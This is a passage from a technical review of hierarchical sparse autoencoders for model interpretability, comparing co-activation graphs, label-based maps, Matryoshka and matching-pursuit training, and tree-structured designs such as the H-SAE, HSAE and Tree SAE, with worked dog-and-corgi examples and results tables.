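For a standard TopK SAE, this left about a third of the latents in the graph, nearly all of them on two levels. A lower threshold would give a larger graph, but with more parents that are inactive when their children are active.

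The last step can make a graph look more orderly than the data. Suppose the dog latent fires on 90 of 100 corgi tokens, and the animal latent on 900 of 1,000 dog tokens. Both edges reach the threshold of 0.9. But the 100 dog tokens that the animal latent misses might include all 90 that are also corgi tokens, so the animal latent might never fire on a corgi token. The graph would still show the same path from "animal" to "corgi" as it would if the animal latent fired on every corgi token.

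Near-duplicate latents also create loops, because two latents that fire on almost the same tokens each qualify as the other's parent. Whoever builds the graph has to merge the two latents or drop one of the edges.

The choice of measure can determine whether there is a graph at all. Grandien's team also tested a matching pursuit SAE, which selects latents one at a time so that each explains what the earlier ones left over. They ran it on embeddings from CLIP, an image model trained with captions. Co-activation gave an empty graph, while masked cosine similarity gave one of about 500 latents. The children in that graph, however, were if anything less specific than their parents.

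### When coverage picks the wrong parent

A latent that fires on 96% of all tokens will also fire on about 96% of the tokens where any unrelated latent fires. With a threshold of 0.9, it would count as a parent of nearly every other latent. One remedy is to divide the coverage by the parent's overall firing rate. If the dog latent fires on 1% of all tokens, its coverage of 0.95 is 95 times what we would expect by chance. The ratio is only about 1 for the latent that fires on 96% of tokens.

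*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that this remedy would miss. In an SAE for GPT-2 Small, one latent fired on 20% of the test tokens and had no readable meaning. Its direction was close to the one along which the activation vectors vary most. Most of the readable latents identified as its children had perfect coverage, meaning that this latent fired whenever they did. The coverage expected by chance is only 0.2, so the ratio of actual to expected coverage would be 5.

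The second case is a latent for time, which fires mainly on words such as "today", "morning" and "weekdays". Coverage assigned it three children. Two were special cases of time, but the third fires on "Republican" and "Democrat". It was included because the time latent also fires weakly on these words, and coverage counts any strength above zero.

Requiring a minimum activation strength would remove this edge. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counts a latent as active only when it reaches at least 20% of its maximum. However, partial absorption can make a true parent fire only weakly when its child fires, so this rule would also delete some correct edges.

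Both cases come from SAEs that Cao designed so that a latent can fire only when its assigned parent does. Every assigned pair therefore has perfect coverage, so such mismatches may be less common in ordinary dictionaries. Cao and colleagues also found one in a Matryoshka SAE, where one of two children with a coverage of about 0.98 was unrelated to its parent. In a TopK SAE, all five children they examined for one parent were related to it. These examples show that a child can have high coverage and still be unrelated to its parent, but they are too few to show how often this happens.

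Co-occurrence can also link a parent and child that are really related, even though the child isn't a kind of the parent. In one of Grandien's graphs, "pool" is the parent of swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The graph probably describes CLIP accurately, because CLIP's training on captions places images described with the same word close together. But it would mislead a reader who expects a hierarchy of kinds.

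*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) suggests that relations between SAE latents are very often merely predictive, meaning that one latent helps predict where the other will fire without covering the same cases. It examines 916 edges in the central part of a graph of latents and counts an edge as taxonomic if the two latents share at least half of their top eight tokens. By this test, 99.6% of those edges were merely predictive, as were 95.2% of 3,409 other edges. The test is too strict for broad concepts, though, because an "animal" latent may fire on hundreds of different words, and "corgi" need not be among its top eight.

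Two concepts can often occur together without the model using one to compute the other, so *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) builds two graphs. One links concepts that tend to occur together, and the other uses a transcoder to trace which concepts in one layer appear to support concepts in the next.

### The reconstruction condition

To exclude false parents, Cao and colleagues add a second requirement, which they call the reconstruction condition. Both latents in a pair must help to rebuild the child's concept. The score is

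S(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p)

where d_p and d_c are the decoder directions of the parent and the child, and d\* is the true direction of the child's concept. All three have length 1. Because the score is the smaller of the two dot products, a pair scores well only if both latents point partly along the true direction.

In the dog and corgi example, a corgi has the vector p + c, so d\* is (p + c)/√2. The table compares three possible pairs.

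| Parent and child | d\* · d_p | d\* · d_c | Score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "corgi", faithful dictionary | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| "Dog" and "corgi", absorbed dictionary | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Unrelated dense latent and "corgi" | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 1 |

Coverage alone accepts the dense latent, and the reconstruction score alone accepts the absorbed pair. Only the faithful pair meets both conditions.

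A real example also shows why one condition isn't enough. One child of the "time" latent represents "Monday". Among all latents, the time latent was the third-closest match to the true direction for "Monday". The second-closest fires on "Mon" and "Poly" and seems to represent numerical prefixes. The reconstruction condition alone would have ranked this latent above the time latent as the parent.

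Nobody knows the true direction d\*, so Cao's team estimate it with a linear probe trained to distinguish the tokens on which the child fires from all others. The estimate could be misleading. Other dogs also contain p, so a probe can separate corgis from everything else using c alone. It would then point along c, and the true parent would score 0. The high rank of the time latent suggests that this doesn't always happen, but the probe may sometimes cause a low score even when the pair is a true parent and child.

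In their tests, a pair meets the reconstruction condition if both latents are among the five that best match the probe. In TopK SAEs, pairs with higher coverage generally passed more often, so coverage is informative on average, despite its failures. The team also compared four versions of masked cosine similarity on their own SAEs. The version that treats each latent as on or off found the most valid pairs, and the one that uses activation strengths scaled by their maximum values, as in the Matryoshka paper, found the fewest.

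### Hierarchies built from labels

Another approach arranges latents by their descriptions instead of their activations. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) built an interactive tool for this called Concept Explorer. They tested it on an SAE with 36,864 latents for SmolLM2, a small open model. GPT5-mini wrote a short description of each latent from the 16 contexts where the latent was most active, and an embedding model turned each description into a vector.

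The tool connects each description to its nearest neighbours and simulates random walks along the connections. The latents that these walks visit most often become landmarks, which form the next, coarser level. The tool repeats this to build several levels and draws each as a two-dimensional map. A user can select a landmark, open a new map of the latents in its region, and read their descriptions and top contexts.

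In the case study, Marcílio-Jr and Eler found a cluster of latents for punctuation, and within it a rare latent for dashes and list markers. Elsewhere, they opened a landmark with 20 latents in its region. The new map separated programming tokens and decorative symbols from placeholder markers and from list separators. The case study is a demonstration by the tool's developers and does not test whether other people find features faster or understand the model better with the tool.

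The landmarks at the coarse levels are ordinary latents that happen to be well connected, not broader concepts. The landmark for a region of dog breeds might be "labrador", for example. The person doing the analysis named the broad categories in the case study, such as "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". Concept Explorer therefore lets users zoom in and out, but it doesn't provide descriptions that fit everything beneath a landmark.

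Errors in the descriptions also carry over into the map. The prompt to GPT5-mini marked each active token with double angle brackets. One description mentions words "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup", and the case study gives the same brackets as an example of a placeholder marker. Some of the map's structure may therefore come from the prompt rather than SmolLM2.

A language model could supply the missing summaries. Grandien and colleagues cite recent methods that use language models to build taxonomies from text. Given a dictionary's labels, such a method could write a parent label like "dog breeds" even if no latent represents that concept. But the method would rely on what its language model had learned about dogs, and would probably put "corgi" under "dog" whether or not the model under study related the two. Wittenmayer and colleagues give a similar reason for avoiding hierarchies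 from language models: the hierarchies may not match the structure in the data or the model's reasoning. Researchers could use firing counts to check a proposed link between two latents, but not a link to a parent that has no latent.

Wittenmayer's team use the graph to improve the labels instead. They name a latent by finding the word whose vector is most similar to the latent's direction. This works well for broad latents but fails for narrow ones, whose directions may contain only what sets them apart from their parents. So the team first add the directions of a latent's parents to its own, then look for a name. In the dog example, c describes only what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and adding p gives the full corgi vector, p + c.

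## Can training keep broad features alongside narrow ones?

Arranging the latents of a trained dictionary in a graph doesn't change when they fire. If absorption has stopped the dog latent from firing on corgis, the graph can only compensate for that. Some researchers have therefore changed how they train SAEs, to keep broad latents in large dictionaries. The Matryoshka SAE trains small dictionaries inside a large one, and the matching-pursuit SAE reconstructs an activation vector one latent at a time. Neither design records which latents are parents of which others.

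### Dictionaries inside dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues introduced the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. The researcher chooses a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ, the last of which is the size of the whole dictionary. The SAE encodes each activation vector x once, then rebuilds it n times. The reconstruction x̂ₘ uses only the first m latents, and the loss adds up the errors of all n reconstructions:

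loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where m runs over the chosen sizes. A small extra term revives latents that never fire.

In the main experiment, the five sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. A latent among the first 2,048 contributes to all five reconstructions, while one among the last 34,816 contributes only to the fifth. Because the smallest reconstruction must cover every kind of text with only 2,048 latents, training makes those latents useful on many texts, and later latents can then specialise.

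The small dictionary here is part of the large one, unlike dictionaries trained separately, so the latents in each of the five levels also appear in the next. However, the levels only put the latents in order. Researchers still need a measure such as activation coverage to find out whether a corgi latent added in the third level belongs under a dog latent in the first.

### The price of a silent dog latent

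Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the dog direction p, and the full dictionary adds one more latent. A corgi has the vector p + c. If the dog latent fires, it reconstructs p but not c, so the smallest dictionary's squared error is 1. If the dog latent doesn't fire, the smallest dictionary reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2.

| Dictionary | Error with the first latent only | Error with both latents | Total error | Active latents |
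|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: p, then c | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed: p, then p + c | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

An ordinary SAE's loss includes only the error with both latents, which is the same for the two dictionaries, so the absorbed one has the lower loss because it is sparser. Under the nested loss, the absorbed dictionary's error is higher by 1 on every corgi, so absorption lowers the total loss only if having one fewer active latent reduces the sparsity penalty by more than 1.

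A very tight sparsity limit can cancel this effect. If only one latent may fire on each token, the faithful dictionary leaves an error of 1 at each level. Its total error of 2 is no lower than the absorbed dictionary's. The main experiments used BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

### Results on artificial data and language models

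Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a child could occur only with its parent. They trained a standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, each with 20 latents. In the standard SAE, a parent's latent did not fire whenever one of the parent's children was present. In the Matryoshka SAE, the parents' latents fired with or without the children, and each latent's direction was close to that of a true feature, with slight traces of others.

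A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also did well on the small model trained on children's stories. It kept a general latent for female words that still fired on "Lily", and had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

The largest experiment used one layer of Gemma-2-2B and 500 million tokens of text. These are the results at an L0 of 40:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate in the first-letter test | 0.49 | 0.05 |
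| Latents needed to detect one first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance of the activation vectors explained | 72% | 70% |

Reconstruction gets only slightly worse. When the researchers fed the rebuilt vectors back into Gemma, the two SAEs harmed its predictions by similar amounts, especially at higher L0.

Another test measured how well an SAE separates concepts that tend to occur together. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise professions from data in which, for example, nurses were always women, so it partly learned to recognise gender. They then removed the latents for gender and checked whether the classifier became better at recognising professions. The Matryoshka SAEs did considerably better on this test than the six other designs. Their latents' directions also had less in common. A meta-SAE, which rebuilds an SAE's directions from a smaller set of directions, explained 42% of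 the variance in the directions of a Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

The most important result for a hierarchy is that the Matryoshka SAEs' scores improved or held steady on almost every measure as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while other designs' scores often fell. We would expect this if enlarging a Matryoshka dictionary adds detail without losing the broad latents.

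Training took about 50% longer with five nested sizes. On a small model that plays chess, the design had no clear advantage and did somewhat worse at high L0. Bussmann and colleagues suggest this may be because the chess model's vectors have only 512 entries, so a high L0 is large compared with the number of entries.

The top level also shortens the reading less than one might hope. Cao and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with four nested sizes on GPT-2 Small. At an L0 of 32, about 21 of the 32 latents active on an average token came from the first 1,536, which make up only 6% of the dictionary. A reader who looked only at the broadest level would still have to read about two thirds of the active latents.

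### Traces of corgi in the dog latent

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE are narrow SAEs, so they are prone to hedging. In the earlier example, where one dog text in four was about a corgi, the best direction for a single latent was about 0.96p + 0.29c. In a Matryoshka SAE with a second latent in the outer level, the corgi component c in the dog latent also worsens the full reconstruction of texts about other dogs. If we ignore sparsity and weight both levels equally, the best direction for the dog latent is then about 0.99p + 0.16c, which roughly halves the corgi component.

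If the inner level counts only a quarter as much as the outer one, the corgi part falls further, to 0.07. But the penalty for a pure dog latent that does not activate on a corgi also falls, from 1 to 0.25, so absorption becomes more likely. Chanin and colleagues propose weighting the levels to balance the two faults. They found that this can produce cleaner latents but does not eliminate either fault.

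Bussmann and colleagues tried a version of this, in which each level's weight is proportional to the number of latents it adds. With shorter training, it matched BatchTopK on the quality of Gemma's predictions, which the equally weighted version did not. However, the proportional version had more absorption and was worse at separating gender from profession.

They also tried stopping the outer levels from influencing how the inner latents develop. Absorption improved at low L0, but several other scores got worse. Hedging may partly explain the worse scores, since in the dog example this change would restore the full tilt of 0.29.

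The number of levels involves a similar compromise. Three levels gave results closer to those of an ordinary SAE. Ten reduced absorption slightly, but made the latents harder to describe automatically and degraded Gemma's predictions more. Bussmann and colleagues chose five as a reasonable balance. Because the researchers set this number, it is not evidence that the model organises its concepts into five levels.

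### Nesting by sparsity

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, use the name Matryoshka for a different design. All the reconstructions draw on the whole dictionary, but each may use a different number of active latents. The SAE rebuilds the vector from its 2 strongest latents, then from its 4 strongest, its 8 strongest and so on. If x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction at level i, the loss is

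loss = Σ αᵢ ‖x − x̂ᵢ‖²

The weights αᵢ are either equal across levels or larger for the sparser ones. After training, the user can keep any number of latents or drop the limit.

The strongest latents differ from one input to the next and need not be broad, although Zaigrajew and colleagues expect the sparsest levels to capture coarse concepts. Suppose the levels allow one and two active latents. On a corgi, the absorbed dictionary rebuilds p + c exactly at both levels, so its total error is 0, while the faithful dictionary leaves an error of 1 at the sparser level. This loss therefore favours absorption in the same example where nesting by dictionary size discourages it.

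The design was better at its other aim, accurate reconstruction without a fixed limit on active latents. On embeddings from the image model CLIP, with eight latents for every entry of the embedding, the results included:

| SAE | Variance left unexplained | Share of latents inactive |
|---|---|---|
| TopK with k = 64 | 17.2% | 95% |
| TopK with k = 256 | 1.1% | 90% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on sparse levels | 0.7% | 83% |
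| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.2% | 75% |

These reconstructions are accurate, but they use many latents. There are eight latents for each number in the original embedding, and an image activates 17% of them, or about 1.4 per number. A reader would need one of the sparser levels, where the reconstruction is less accurate.

### One latent at a time

An ordinary encoder compares every latent with the original activation vector in a single step. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, replaced this step with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. The encoder works as follows:

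1. Calculate the dot product of each latent's direction with the vector.
2. Choose the latent with the largest dot product and use that number as its strength.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution, its direction times its strength, from the vector.
4. Repeat with what remains, until the remainder is small enough or the number of steps reaches a limit.

Suppose the dictionary has the directions (1, 0, 0) for "dog", (0, 1, 0) for what distinguishes corgis from other dogs, and (0, 0.8, 0.6) for what distinguishes dachshunds. A text about a corgi produces the vector (2, 1, 0).

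| Step | Vector to explain | Dog | Corgi | Dachshund | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | Dog, at strength 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | Corgi, at strength 1 |

After the second step, nothing remains. An ordinary encoder with the same directions and no offsets would also activate the dachshund latent at 0.8, because the corgi and dachshund directions are similar. Matching pursuit avoids this by removing the corgi part before it can activate the dachshund latent.

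Each subtraction leaves a remainder that is perpendicular to the latent just chosen. If r is the vector before the step and d is the chosen direction, with length 1, the remainder is r − (d · r)d. Its dot product with d is d · r − d · r = 0. The squared length of the remainder falls by the square of the latent's strength, d · r, at each step. In this example it falls from 5 to 1 and then to 0. An extra step therefore never makes the reconstruction worse.

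Costa and colleagues connect this to a property they call conditional orthogonality, based on Park's geometry of concepts. A dictionary has this property if directions at different levels of the hierarchy are perpendicular, while those at the same level may overlap. The example dictionary has it, since "dog" is perpendicular to both breeds and the breeds overlap only with each other, with a cosine of 0.8. The algorithm guarantees only that the remainder is perpendicular to the most recently chosen direction, but in practice it was often nearly perpendicular to all the earlier ones too.

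### Strong on artificial trees

Costa and colleagues tested the design on artificial data adapted from the Matryoshka study, with 11 parent features, three of which had three children each. They varied the correlation between siblings' directions from 0 to 0.9.

Ordinary SAEs absorbed the parents' directions into the children's latents even when the siblings' directions were perpendicular. The Matryoshka SAE avoided this in some runs but failed in others. When it succeeded, it made siblings' directions point slightly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered every feature at correlations of 0 and 0.3, and partly succeeded at 0.6. At 0.9 it kept the levels separate but selected only one child latent for each parent.

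The test suited matching pursuit because the researchers made the true directions perpendicular across levels. Conditions also differed between designs, as they trained the other SAEs to an average of 1.36 active latents but let matching pursuit continue until the remainder was small or no new latents became active.

On four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more of the variance than other designs with the same number of active latents. It also let users choose that number after training. Its error kept falling as more latents were active, whereas a TopK SAE's error could rise when it used more than it had in training. Costa and colleagues saw the same pattern in a preliminary test on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories.

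The directions in its dictionaries overlapped more than those in ordinary SAEs, but the latents active together on one input overlapped less. This fits the idea that similar latents can share a dictionary as long as they rarely fire together.

### Weak on absorption in GPT-2

In 2026, Cao and colleagues compared the designs on GPT-2 Small, using dictionaries of about 24,600 latents. The matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did significantly worse than plain TopK SAEs on absorption and splitting. Their latents resembled one another more, and automatic descriptions predicted their firing less well, especially when more latents were active. The Matryoshka SAEs did much better than TopK on absorption and splitting.

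A possible reason is that choosing the best match does not protect a broad latent. Suppose the dictionary contains the dog latent's direction p and the combined direction (p + c)/√2, and the vector is p + c. The dot products are 1 for the dog latent and 1.41 for the combined one. Matching pursuit chooses the combined latent, which reconstructs the whole vector, so the dog latent does not activate. With the faithful directions p and c, matching pursuit would need two steps to reconstruct the vector.

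In the artificial data, the strengths of parent and child varied independently, so a single combined latent could rarely rebuild both exactly. The strengths of real features may vary less independently, or the true directions in GPT-2 may not be perpendicular across levels. The comparison by Cao and colleagues doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Costa and colleagues say they intended the matching-pursuit SAE as a tool for studying a particular kind of structure, not as a superior design. They warn that it may work poorly on flat or tangled structures. The results on GPT-2 show that good reconstruction does not reliably indicate whether a dictionary keeps its broad latents intact.

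### Use in public dictionaries

Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models. The collection covers every layer of the base and chat versions of five model sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* describes the method as "a version of Matryoshka loss" and gives reduced absorption as the reason for using it. Researchers who study these models can therefore use existing dictionaries trained to keep broad latents instead of training their own.

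The same SAEs are also trained with a penalty on latents that fire very often. McDougall and colleagues report that a strong version of this penalty can remove all latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. That should eliminate some meaningless latents that would otherwise look like parents of every other latent. But a latent for punctuation could also fire that often, so the penalty may suppress the broadest concepts, which Matryoshka training is supposed to keep.

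McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind list whether Matryoshka SAEs help with feature splitting as an open problem. In the announcement, the team says it has made fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tries to refine the design so that the latents are less redundant and their meanings more stable. It points out that nested training keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful ones will appear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

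## Can an algorithm learn the tree itself?

Unlike Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs, several designs from 2025 and 2026 store the links between parent and child latents in the SAE itself, so training shapes the latents and the tree together. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) notes that sparse coding work from before SAEs also used a tree to restrict which dictionary entries could be active together.

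The designs differ in what a child feature contributes. In the H-SAE and the Tree SAE, a child adds detail to what its parent has already reconstructed. In the HSAE, a separate design despite its similar name, the children together form a finer-grained replacement for the parent.

### H-SAE: a small SAE under each latent

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) bases the H-SAE's structure on the geometry that Park and colleagues had described. In that geometry, the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a vector that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. The distinguishing vectors for all the breeds should fit in a subspace with only a few dimensions.

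The top level of an H-SAE is an ordinary TopK SAE. Each of its latents also has a small SAE of its own, with 16 or 64 child latents. An activation vector x passes through the H-SAE as follows:

1. The top SAE calculates a strength for every parent latent and keeps the 32 strongest.
2. For each of these parents, a matrix V shortens x from 2,304 numbers to 4 or 8.
3. The parent's small SAE encodes the short vector and keeps only the strongest child.
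4. A second matrix U turns the small SAE's output back into a vector of full length.
5. The H-SAE adds up the contributions of the parents and the children.

In symbols, with z for a parent's strength and d for its direction,

x̂ = Σ [z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j x)]

where the sum runs over the active parents.

Suppose the dog latent has the direction (1, 0, 0) and its subspace consists of the last two entries, with the directions (1, 0) for corgis and (0, 1) for dachshunds. A text about a corgi produces the vector (2, 1, 0). The dog latent fires at strength 2, which contributes (2, 0, 0), and V keeps the last two entries of the original vector, (1, 0). The corgi child fires most strongly, at strength 1, and U turns its output into (0, 1, 0). Adding the two contributions gives the original vector, (2, 1, 0).

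The small SAE containing the corgi child runs only if the dog latent is among the 32 strongest, so a child can never fire in place of its own parent. Absorption can still happen at the top level if another top-level latent represents corgis.

The loss has two main terms and two small penalties:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + 0.1 × ‖x − x̂_top‖² + penalties

Here x̂_top is the reconstruction from the parents alone. Without this term, a parent could switch on its small SAE and contribute nothing itself. On a corgi text with the vector p + c, a parent that contributes the dog direction p leaves an error of 1, which adds 0.1 to the loss. A parent that leaves the whole vector to its child adds 0.2 to the loss.

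The first penalty is an L1 penalty on the strengths. The second discourages duplicates by pushing each parent's encoder row to be perpendicular to the other parents' decoder directions. Muchane and colleagues removed either or both in tests on Gemma's unembedding vectors and saw no obvious difference in the latents. They kept the second penalty because it reduced the number of latents that never fired.

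### Reconstruction and computing cost

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activation vectors from layer 20 of Gemma 2-2B, recorded while the model processed Wikipedia articles in many languages. An H-SAE with 64 children per parent rebuilt the vectors about as well as a standard TopK SAE that needs four times as much computation.

The small SAEs add little computation because most of them stay switched off. With about 16,000 parents, comparing x with every parent takes about 37 million multiplications. If each parent has 16 children and a subspace of four dimensions, the dictionary gains about 260,000 children, but the 32 active small SAEs add only about 0.6 million multiplications, or less than 2%.

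However, the H-SAE can use 32 parents and 32 children on each token, whereas the standard SAEs used only 32 latents in total. Description length, the number of bits needed to record which latents are active and how strongly, gives a fairer comparison. With 7-bit strengths, 32 latents from a list of 16,000 take about 672 bits per token. The H-SAE takes 1,024, because each child adds only 11 bits, 4 to identify it among 16 and 7 for its strength. A standard SAE with 64 active latents would take 1,344 bits. The tree encodes the extra latents in fewer bits, but part of the improvement in reconstruction comes from a longer description.

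### Marriages, airports and the Smurfs

One parent latent fires on references to marriage, including the Serbian word "svadba" and the Hindi word "shaadi", and has children for divorce, engagement and marriage itself. Another fires on airports, and its children represent American airports, the word "airport" and the size of an airport. Only the first of these is a kind of airport.

For a token in the name of Peyo, the creator of the Smurfs, the H-SAE used a parent latent for syllables that sound like "pay", a child latent for the spelling "Pey" and a separate latent for comic books. A standard SAE used latents for words ending in "ey" and words beginning with "Pe", but none of its 32 active latents represented comic books.

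Muchane's team consider general automated scores misleading for abstract latents, so they relied on examples and two narrower tests. In the first-letter test, the H-SAE showed less absorption than standard SAEs, and its absorption increased more slowly as the dictionary grew.

The second test checked whether the SAEs use separate latents for the same concept in different languages. The researchers translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. The English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the standard SAE. The overlap was also higher in the H-SAE for the other five pairs of languages, by similar margins.

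The second level often contributes little. In a test on unembedding vectors, the word "Queen" activated a parent for kings at a strength of about 0.5, but the chosen child's strength was almost zero. Children activated strongly when they were relevant, as when "Chicago" activated a parent for US states and its child for the Midwest. The design always selects one child, even when none fits, so it is useful that the child's strength can be close to zero. But this also means that many tokens get only a one-level description.

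Muchane and colleagues still found latents that were hard to interpret, and the reconstruction was far from perfect. They don't know whether this is a limit of dictionary learning in general. The H-SAE learned meaningful latents from the unembedding vectors only after the researchers whitened them, which suggests that squared distance may be the wrong measure of error.

### A third level, on images

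*Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) adapts the H-SAE to image classifiers that already have labels for broad concepts, such as "contains fruit". It trains the H-SAE on the classifier's representations of these concepts, so the parents should capture narrower concepts, such as apples, and the children still narrower ones, such as red apples. Up to 16 children can fire under each parent instead of one.

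On artificial images of kitchens, the final classifier scored an average of 0.80 at recognising the narrower concepts and 0.79 at recognising the narrowest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These averages leave out concepts for which no latent scored above 0.7. Correcting the classifier's predictions about discovered concepts sometimes improved its final answers and sometimes made them worse. The design could in principle have any number of discovered levels, but Hill and colleagues tested only two, and only on images.

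### HSAE: parents as sums of their children

Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, use feature splitting to learn about the tree. Their HSAE consists of four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each SAE rebuilds the activation vector on its own, using about 50 active latents per token. A latent in one SAE can have children in the next larger one.

Let f be a latent's contribution, which is its strength times its direction. The loss is

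loss = Σ (loss of each SAE) + 0.01 × Σ ‖f_parent − Σ f_child‖²

The second sum runs over all parents, and pushes each parent's contribution towards the total contribution of its children.

Suppose the dog parent contributes p on a corgi text. The squared difference between parent and child is 1 if the corgi child contributes p + c, but 2 if it contributes only c. The loss therefore favours a corgi child that includes the dog direction. The squared difference is also 2 if the child contributes p + c and the parent doesn't fire, so the loss favours a parent that fires on corgi texts too. In a single dictionary, a combined direction like p + c is a sign of absorption, but here the dog latent belongs to a separate SAE that has to reconstruct the activations without the corgi latent.

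Random swaps strengthen the connection. At each training step, the HSAE replaces about 5% of the latents' contributions with those of their children before it calculates the reconstruction error. The children therefore have to work as substitutes for their parent. (Read literally, the paper's formula would swap the other 95%, but the paper also says that rates of zero leave the SAEs independent, which fits only the 5% reading.)

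The links start as guesses and change during training. Every 5,000 steps, each latent's parent is reset to the latent in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder row. The 20% of latents with the weakest matches get no parent. One pass over the 100 million training vectors takes about 98,000 steps, enough to update the links 19 times. Using decoder directions or co-activation to choose the parents gave nearly the same results.

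### Walking down the "time" tree

In an HSAE trained on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, one of the broadest latents fires on references to time in general. It has one child latent for the scale of a single day and another for longer periods.

- The daily branch divides into "today" and "tonight", the word "day", and parts of the day such as "morning" or "pm".
- The longer branch includes a latent for adverbs of time and another for units such as "week".

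A reader could easily find "morning", but the divisions follow more than one principle. The second level separates times by length, and the third also separates them by grammar. Luo and colleagues warn that their labels oversimplify what the latents do, and that a child latent can fire when its parent doesn't.

A tree about science shows the same mixture. Under "scientific disciplines", one latent fires on the words "science" and "scientists" and another on names such as "biology" and "physics".

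### How closely the HSAE's levels agree

To measure agreement, Luo and colleagues predicted that a parent would fire whenever at least one of its children did. They then counted the mismatches between this prediction and the parent's actual behaviour, a measure called the Hamming distance. They also tested versions of the HSAE with one component removed or changed.

| Version | Distance (lower is better) |
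|---|---|
| Separately trained SAEs, linked afterwards | 36.1 |
| HSAE without the loss that ties parents to children | 29.7 |
| HSAE with links fixed early in training | 24.2 |
| HSAE with a parent for every latent | 24.0 |
| HSAE with at most two children per parent | 22.8 |
| HSAE without random swaps | 22.2 |
| Full HSAE | 21.3 |

The loss that pulls parents towards the sum of their children matters most, and the swaps add little. But that loss should lower this distance whether or not the links make sense. Better evidence comes from a language model that was shown examples for 5,000 pairs and judged more of the HSAE's links to be hierarchical than those between separately trained SAEs.

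Parents are still often inactive when their children are active. On Gemma's layer 13, activation coverage averaged 0.77, which means that parents were inactive for nearly a quarter of their children's activations. The separately trained SAEs averaged 0.66. If the gaps at each level were independent, only about 45% of the activations at the lowest level would have all three of their ancestors active. In Qwen3-4B, coverage was only 0.35, barely above the 0.31 for separate SAEs.

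The HSAE reduces absorption within each dictionary. On a scale where 1 means no absorption, it scored 0.922 at the largest size and an ordinary SAE scored 0.844, so the HSAE halved the measured absorption. At the smallest size, both scored about 0.98. The two reconstructed their inputs almost equally well, and results on other standard tests were mixed.

The number of levels is fixed in advance, which Luo and colleagues list as a limitation. They also can't tell whether the remaining disagreement between parents and children comes from their method or from features that have no hierarchy. About 50 latents fire per token in the smallest SAE as well as the largest, so a reader who moves to the upper levels gets broader labels but has just as many to read for each token.

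### Tree SAE: no child without its parent

Cao and colleagues put the whole tree into one dictionary. In their main experiments, the Tree SAE has 24,576 latents in either two or four levels. Each latent below the top can have one parent in any earlier level, or none. Its strength is

f\* = f if the parent fires, and 0 otherwise

where f is the strength that an ordinary encoder would give it. The parent has to pass the same test, so a latent at the bottom fires only if all its ancestors do.

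This rule guarantees perfect activation coverage, but not that parent and child are related. The loss is meant to exclude unrelated pairs by requiring the first level alone, then the first two levels, and so on, to rebuild the activation vector:

loss = Σ ‖x̂₁ + … + x̂_l − x‖²

where l runs over the levels. Like the Matryoshka loss, this measures the error of each level together with those above it. A small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing.

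For example, let the vector for a text about corgis have length 1 and point equally along the dog direction p and the corgi direction c. We assume that a child feature adds whatever its parent has left out, and that both fire at the best possible strengths.

| Direction of the parent | Error from the parent alone | Error from both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to dogs | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Dog" | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
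| "Corgi" itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary loss includes only the error from the parent and child together, so it gives no reason to prefer the dog parent to the unrelated one. The cumulative loss does, but it gives the best score to a parent that has become a corgi latent. A proof by Cao and colleagues, which considers only one child, allows for this outcome. A parent with several breeds beneath it can't point towards all of them at once, which should push it back towards "dog".

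### Finding work for idle latents

A latent that never fires receives no training signal, so it can't improve. This happens easily in a tree. If a parent fires on one token in 10,000 and a child on 5% of those, the child fires only once in 200,000 tokens.

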